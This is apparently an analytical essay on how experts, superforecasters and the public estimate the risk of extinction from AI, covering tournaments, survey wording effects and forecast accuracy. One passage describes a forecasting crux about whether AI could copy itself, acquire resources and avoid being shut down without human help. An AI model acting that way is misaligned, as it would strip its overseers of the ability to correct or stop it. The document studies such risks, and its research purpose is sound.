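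Karger puts little weight on even this much convergence. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they were not after months of discussion. The experts may also have been reacting to news about growing interest in AI safety. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. More experts might have changed their minds if the dropouts had stayed, but Karger doubts it because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

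Participants' accounts suggest that they never properly discussed many of the arguments. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thin and would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman abilities. He met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look at it closely.

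Another participant, commenting on the announcement of the results, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. The team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames. In one group, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. Some answers were plainly careless, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and compared others to an argument between two ten-year-olds.

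Some of the better exchanges stalled over what counts as evidence. An expert would base a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion. More time would not have helped them unless they first agreed on how much weight to give an informed opinion when there are no data.

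Karger and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation for why forecasters' views did not converge. They argue that people who weighed all the evidence carefully should have moved toward each other, but people who look for support for what they already believe would not, especially if they will never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They cite the finding that strong believers in AI risk made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones.

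That finding also fits a more charitable explanation. Karger remarks that a flat line and an exponential curve look much the same near the beginning. Two people can therefore expect almost the same events until 2030 and disagree completely about 2100 without either being careless or stubborn. For the same reason, the short-term questions have not settled the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

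### Paying people to predict each other

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the institute uses reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will answer. If you think the group's members are good at finding the truth and are trying hard to do so, your best guess about their answer should be close to your best guess about the truth. The choice of group matters a great deal. Karger's example is predicting what a random person in New York would say about a complicated subject, where the sensible guess might be 50% whatever the facts are.

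The institute tested reciprocal scoring on short-range questions with known outcomes. It divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. The first group just gave forecasts, the second was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring, at least when the target group has a record of accuracy on similar questions.

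No group has such a record for extinction, and here the method may reward people for guessing the consensus. Suppose an AI researcher believes the risk is 10% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5%. The researcher scores best by predicting 0.5%, even after finding an excellent argument that the superforecasters have not heard. If everyone expects the others to give a low number, low predictions will score best whether or not the risk is low.

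In the tournament, participants gave their own belief about each long-range risk and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Payment depended only on the predictions. The published medians of 0.38% and 3% come from participants' own beliefs, so the pull toward the consensus did not affect them directly. But, like survey answers, they also had no direct financial incentive behind them.

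The institute then found that people who were good at predicting others gave lower estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2100. The best fifth of the superforecasters (16 people) gave a median of 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best fifth of the AI experts (5 people) gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. If people who predict others well also predict events well, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates more. Hadshar notes some evidence that they do on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for questions about 2100.

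There are less flattering explanations. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may just know each other's views. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the other participants were, but someone can misjudge the opinions of a few dozen people and still be right about AI. The result for experts is fragile in any case, because the top group included only five of them.

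In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues recommend measures such as reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and propose using them to judge explanations and policy options. That role seems right, because reciprocal scoring can show whether people understand those they disagree with, which is useful when a debate has stalled.

### A smaller group and one subject

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a longer discussion of AI alone, which should have brought people closer together if the main obstacle in the tournament had been too little effort on too many questions. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism.

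*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which skeptics and concerned participants read background material, debated online and met in video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political attention AI received after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the skeptics had told them.

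By the end, members of each group could summarize the other side's arguments well, which is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding and laziness don't explain the disagreement. However, the institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and they may be harder to persuade than most. This selection also means that 0.12% and 20% don't necessarily represent the views of superforecasters and experts in general.

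Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average 25%, because a person who expects the evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. The crux is useful because either answer would move the estimate by at least 4.7 percentage points.

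One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. A yes would raise the typical skeptic's estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but the skeptics gave this only about a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to barely change their estimates. A no would reassure the concerned participants, because AI would have progressed for years without gaining the abilities they feared. For the median pair of opponents, the expected effect of the answer was to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. More familiar topics of debate, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, made weak cruxes.

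The two groups were much closer on the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100 (the skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The skeptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

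The two groups disagreed about timing, but perhaps not only about timing. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that decides what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. The thousand-year question covered a broader kind of harm than the one the groups had spent eight weeks arguing about, so a skeptic could answer 30% and still think extinction very unlikely.

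Rosenberg and colleagues found that the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others when it arrived, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. Neither starting point can be tested by 2030. For both groups, one of the more informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that participants relied on their peers' views as well as on the arguments.

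### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's figures are now four years old. For more recent ones, the institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

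| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Introducing LEAP* gives rough weights for the two scenarios. In an earlier wave, the average expert gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario also lies between 2% and 10%, the overall probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This calculation is rough because it combines medians and averages from different waves. The scenario percentages are also hard to interpret, because the question asked what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario was the closest to reality. A world closest to the rapid scenario could still fall well short of it.

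Even assuming rapid progress, the estimate of 10% is below the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for catastrophe by 2100 with no assumption about progress. The two groups included different experts and the 2022 group was small, so this is weak evidence that experts have become less worried. But it does count against the idea that four years of fast progress have made them much more worried about mass death.

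In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen on the way to a catastrophe. Some thought smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

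Superforecasters on the panel were a little more pessimistic than experts about those smaller disasters. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Both superforecasters and experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Respondents most often expected it to be an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Superforecasters evidently don't dismiss harm from AI in general, and their disagreement with experts in 2022 was about how likely the worst outcomes were.

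### What prediction platforms can add

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms update continuously and let anyone take part. But market prices cannot show how likely extinction is, because people who bet on it would never collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by 2100 is worthless to its buyer, and its seller would never have to pay. Its price would stay near zero even if every trader expected extinction.

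Reversing the contract, so that it pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives, does not help. It pays out in every future where the buyer could use the money, so the buyer can treat it as a safe investment. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar in 74 years is worth about 5 cents today. The contract would trade at around that price whether traders thought the risk was 0.4% or 30%, and its price would move mostly with interest rates.

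Metaculus avoids part of this problem because its users compete for points and reputation, not money, but they still cannot earn points after extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* answers a similar objection to the 2022 tournament by arguing that, with probabilities this low, forecasters would gain too little from shading their answers to bother. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% has a squared error of 0.0009 and one of 0.38% has an error of about 0.00001, where the maximum is 1. An honest user therefore loses almost nothing by giving a high estimate, but users also have little incentive to spend a week on the question.

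Forecasts could still be scored after a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, so questions about one are less distorted than questions about extinction. But Metaculus estimates have varied a great deal. Hadshar lists a 3.99% chance that a failure of AI would reduce the human population by more than 10% by 2100, and 1.9% for extinction. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the platform's estimate for AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the same year, its estimate for a catastrophe from any cause rose only from 30% to 38%, so the share due to AI roughly doubled, from a fifth to two-fifths.

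In May 2023 the institute asked a few of the tournament's forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers in light of the same news, and most did not. Metaculus users were already much more worried than the superforecasters in 2022, when the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 9%. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this is because the site is popular with people who take existential risk seriously. Users choose which questions to answer, and those who find the topic absurd will probably forecast something else.

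## Experiments on how the question is asked

Most of the estimates so far are percentages that people gave in answer to one wording of the question. Researchers have also asked about much the same event while changing the wording, the answer format or the information around the question. The answers changed, in one case by a factor of more than half a million.

### Percentages against odds

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare the public with the participants in its 2022 tournament. When it asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. Both answers lie between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says he at first wondered whether the institute had learned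 anything by asking superforecasters and experts.

The institute then asked the same sample again in a different format. It listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance." Their median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the estimates given as percentages.

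The percentages probably overstate what many respondents believed. Karger thinks people who name a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about extinction from AI. When asked if that meant a 0% chance, she said it was not zero but maybe 15%.

But the odds are also hard to believe. Tournament participants put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million is about 600 times lower, even though it was supposed to cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. When the institute removed the least likely events from its list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or they may just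 be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only mean that the risk is very low, the number they give depends on which events are on the list.

The experiment also changed the format and the examples at once. People commenting on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving the examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), or by keeping the "1-in-X" format and using only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

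Other research suggests that the format matters even without examples. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that people perceived the same risk as about 30 percentage points higher when they read it as "1 in x" than when they read it as a percentage. Someone expressing a given level of worry would therefore choose a smaller probability in the "1 in x" format, though the difference may shrink for very small risks. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people sometimes gave lower estimates when asked how often avalanches would occur per 100 slopes or days than when asked for a percentage chance. Neither effect is close to a factor of 600,000, so the examples, or the combination of the two changes, probably caused most of that difference.

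Examples can also raise estimates. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the US is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised this to one in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of about one in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, but it shows how researchers can test question formats on rare events with known frequencies. In September 2024 Karger said that his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind, and that some formats had produced more accurate answers among the first few hundred people. The results still might not apply to extinction, which has no known frequency.

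### Different wordings in the Expert Survey

AI researchers react to wording too. In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one version of its question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results:

| Cause named in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
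| "Future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "Future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances," within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Somebody could also design a deadly virus with an AI system that works as intended. The question about control therefore describes a narrower event, which cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet it drew higher estimates in both years.

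Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should hold similar views on average. If every researcher would have answered both versions consistently, the mean for the narrower event could exceed the mean for the broader one only by chance. With samples as large as those of 2023, chance would produce a gap of at least 3.2 points in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Some researchers' answers must therefore depend on the wording.

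The comparison cannot show how many people would give the narrower event a higher probability. The gap could arise if everyone gave it about 3 points more, or if 8% of people gave it 40 points more and the rest gave the same answer to both questions. The medians also make the effect look larger than it is. In 2023, 47% of those asked about AI advances gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked about control, and this small difference doubled the median.

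Some of the researchers may also have read the control question as "How likely is extinction if humans cannot control advanced AI?" A higher answer to that would be consistent with their answer to the broader question. Otherwise, naming a specific danger may have reminded people of something they had overlooked, in which case their answers to the broader question were too low. Or it may have made the danger seem more likely than they had reason to think, in which case their answers about control were too high.

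The survey contains a much larger inconsistency about dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

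AI Impacts does not know why, but the questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away.

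Answers also depend on whether the question fixes the probability or the year. Researchers asked for the year in which all tasks would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities in fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, gave answers that implied it was 34 years away. Since estimates of risk depend partly on when people expect advanced AI, the form of the question can affect those estimates too.

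### Showing people an argument

If people base their estimates on reasons, a good argument should change those estimates more than an irrelevant one. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of this on about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment if humanity developed it. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated it and gave their estimate again.

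In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%. About 175 people changed their estimate. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had almost no overall effect.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the least effective at raising estimates, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts found that it looked similar to the others overall. One respondent rated an argument for AI risk 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

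In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments below each argument in that round. When it removed them, estimates went up overall. People may have lowered their estimates because they weighed the counterarguments on their merits, or simply because they saw that counterarguments existed.

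The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, suspects the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice.

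Across all formats, the median starting estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%. The institute's college graduates had given a median of 2%, but their question asked only about extinction by 2100 and did not assume that anyone would develop very advanced AI. AI Impacts calls its poll "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors. The poll is good enough to show that short arguments did not produce large, consistent changes, but too rough to rank the arguments.

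### What happens to a small probability

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) notes that people tend to estimate probabilities in multiples of 5 or 10 percentage points. Rounding can raise or lower a small probability. Suppose ten people all believe the risk is 0.5%. If they all write 1% because they don't want to call extinction impossible, both the mean and the median double. If nine write 0% and one writes 5%, the mean is still 0.5% but the median falls to zero. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and writes 1% has multiplied their estimate by 10,000. Since many people are reluctant to say 0% about something they can imagine happening, rounding probably raises very small probabilities more often than it lowers them.

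Anchoring is the tendency for an answer to stay close to a number that the person has just seen. It raises estimates that start below that number and lowers estimates that start above it. In AI Impacts' poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. Its text said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%," and a reader suggested that this number lowered people's estimates, since many had started much higher. The same text would raise the estimate of someone who started at 0.1%. A list that includes one-in-10-million events can lower almost any estimate. Asking for a percentage may itself anchor people, because most percentages they see are between 1 and 99.

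The Expert Survey's five-outcome question requires the answers to add up to 100%. Someone with no idea might give each outcome 20%, which would greatly inflate a small probability. But a very worried researcher has to take points from the other four outcomes to express that worry, and the list is a reminder that things could also go well.

The lowering effect on high answers seems to be stronger among AI researchers. In 2023 the five-outcome question gave a mean of 9% for "extremely bad," compared with 16.2% for the direct question about AI advances, though both medians were 5%. One would expect the five-outcome mean to be higher, because that question assumes that machines will surpass humans at every task, which should make extinction or disempowerment more likely. The same people answered both questions, so a difference between groups is not the main explanation.

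Some people say 50% when they mean that they don't know. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes experiments in which uninformative clues led participants to change their estimates to exactly 50%, even when they had started far from it. Random mistakes cannot explain why so many chose that exact number. Uncertainty about how to judge the evidence may be part of the reason, but the experiments did not measure it. When people answer this way about a small probability, they always bias the estimates upward, and the mean changes much more than the median. If 95 people say 1% and 5 people with no idea say 50%, the mean is 3.45% and the median is 1%.

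Asking people to choose a range can hide whether they expect roughly even odds or have no idea. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose among ranges, and the median answer before the event was "40–60%," which people in either group could have chosen.

### Would experts react in the same way?

At the time of the Karger interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, the institute had not yet repeated the odds experiment with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The tournament results support the point about superforecasters, whose median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, even though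 they answered in percentages.

Another commenter imagined a smaller but still very large effect, in which the change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. Both estimates would be far less alarming, and the experts' would be the lower of the two.

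The researchers in the Expert Survey are a more doubtful case. They are good at mathematics, but few had thought extensively about AI's social impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* accepts that the odds format might lower their answers too. It adds that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with unlikely events, gave higher estimates. This is weak reassurance, since worry may have led these respondents to the subject, and they also answered in percentages.

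AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could easily give some researchers the "1-in-X" format, either with or without examples of rare events. It could then ask everyone how much society should do to reduce the risk. If people who answer "one in a million" want as much done as people who answer "5%," the format has changed the number they write down but not how seriously they take the danger.

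## What resolved forecasts show about the forecasters

Experiments with wording show that estimates are unstable, but not whether they are too high or too low. To judge that, we need forecasts with known answers, and the people who estimate extinction risk have made many. So far, no group has been much more accurate than the others on these forecasts. If one had been, that would be a reason to trust its view of extinction too.

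### Political experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that about 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about 25% of the events they had called certain did not happen.

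The 15% does not apply directly to extinction. Tetlock's questions typically offered three outcomes, such as a rise, a fall or no real change. Someone who knew nothing would have given each a one-in-three chance, so the experts who said 0% were ruling out things that happen quite often. No one would expect 15% of events as unusual as human extinction to occur. But the finding is a good reason to distrust the tournament participants who put extinction from AI at exactly 0%.

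Tetlock and his colleagues then looked for people who forecast better. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Some participants did much better than the rest, and the best of them became known as superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But the time between a forecast made in 2022 and the year 2100 is nearly a hundred times as long as 300 days.

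The best-known claim from these years is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. Researchers used a carefully tuned algorithm to combine many superforecasters' forecasts, then compared the result with prices from the analysts' internal prediction market. That market had little trading, so a price may reflect the opinion of only one or two people. When the amateur forecasters also used a prediction market, it performed about as well as the analysts' market, so much of the 30% may be due to the algorithm.

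### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament allows a fairer comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions under the same rules. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

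| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this counts against the superforecasters depends on how closely the four results were linked. If the results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a 0.2% chance of all four happening and the superforecasters' a 0.003% chance, which would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely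 one, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The evidence would then favor the experts' view by less than 4 to 1. The truth is probably closer to this second case, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results.

The Olympiad result may also make the forecasters look worse than they were. Suppose they give each of ten events a 10% chance of happening by 2025, and one happens, as they expected. If each question stays open until the event happens or until 2050, only that event's question will have resolved by 2025. Anyone who checks the resolved questions then will conclude that the forecasters gave a 10% chance to events that always happen.

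*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this effect with 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. Only 35 had resolved early, with their scheduled dates still in the future, but including them visibly changed the platform's calibration curve. A question about a benchmark score on a fixed date avoids the problem because it resolves on that date whatever the score is.

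Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the actual scores were at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also says that forecasters underestimated progress in the second contest, but it reports that experts underestimated it even more, so it is unclear which group forecast better.

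Both groups in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, so they do not underestimate progress in every field. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology.

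Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the difference between an average participant and a slightly above-average one. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the participants' third percentile.

Combining forecasts affected accuracy much more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a difference more than five times the largest gap between groups. This is why the older comparison with intelligence analysts was so misleading. Combining one group's forecasts well and the other's badly can easily create a gap larger than any real difference in skill.

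Individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Neither method helps to estimate the risk of extinction. Predicting no change means giving extinction a probability of 0%, which would earn a perfect score every year until extinction happened. Extinction can happen only once, so there is no trend to extend. A forecaster could do very well on the 38 questions just by assuming that the status quo would continue, and this would tell us little about how well they judge the chance of a break from it.

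### What a missing correlation can show

Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had called for a new kind of contest about existential risk that would still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy. Ideally, readers could use the short-term scores to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100, but found no consistent pattern. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

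This does rule out a strong relationship between measured accuracy and views on risk. If the two were unrelated, a sample of 169 people would produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15 nineteen times out of twenty. A correlation of 0.4 would almost certainly have shown up. But among the 32 AI specialists, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so the data are much weaker evidence about them.

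The accuracy scores are also a noisy measure of skill. Several of the 38 questions depended on the same developments, so a person who guessed right about language models would do well on many of them. If a person's luck has an average correlation of 0.1 between questions (an invented figure), the 38 questions provide only as much information as 38 / (1 + 37 × 0.1), or about eight, independent ones. That is too few to reliably separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, especially in a group that the organizers had already selected for expertise or forecasting ability.

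Noise of this kind weakens measured correlations. Suppose that people with more true skill give somewhat lower estimates of extinction risk, with a correlation of −0.2, and that the correlation between true skill and measured accuracy is 0.5. The correlation between measured accuracy and risk estimates will then be only −0.1 on average. A study of 169 people would find no statistically significant correlation about 75% of the time, compared with 95% if there were no relationship at all. The null result is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely without a relationship as with this one, so it should barely change anyone's mind about whether a modest relationship exists, positive or negative.

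Two relationships could also cancel out. People who expect technology to advance quickly probably did well on the AI questions and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. If they also tend to give higher estimates of AI risk, accuracy on AI could be related to those estimates even though overall accuracy was not. Scoring people only on AI would not solve the problem, because it would show only that those who expected fast progress were right about a few years of it, perhaps because of one lucky assumption.

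For now, neither side can appeal to its record. The experts matched the superforecasters' accuracy in this tournament, so that accuracy is no reason to give the superforecasters' long-range estimates extra weight. The experts who worried most were not more accurate either. Outside the tournament, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, has published much higher estimates of the risk from AI than the median superforecaster gave. Forecasters who are good at short-range questions can still hold very different views about 2100.

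More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 divided by 0.91). So if progress is slow, many such questions will have to resolve before the superforecasters get much credit for expecting it.

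AI systems may provide a faster test. In September 2026 an AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times points out that developers can give these systems only information from before a certain date and have them forecast events whose outcomes we already know, which nobody can do with people. Researchers could use this to measure how quickly accuracy declines as the questions look further ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to study how accuracy declines on unusual kinds of questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on conditional questions, such as how dangerous advanced AI would be if it arrived soon.

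### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The tournament took place before ChatGPT, so its participants may have been unusually badly prepared for what followed. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the rest of the year, and 421 took part. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the results:

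| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
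| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

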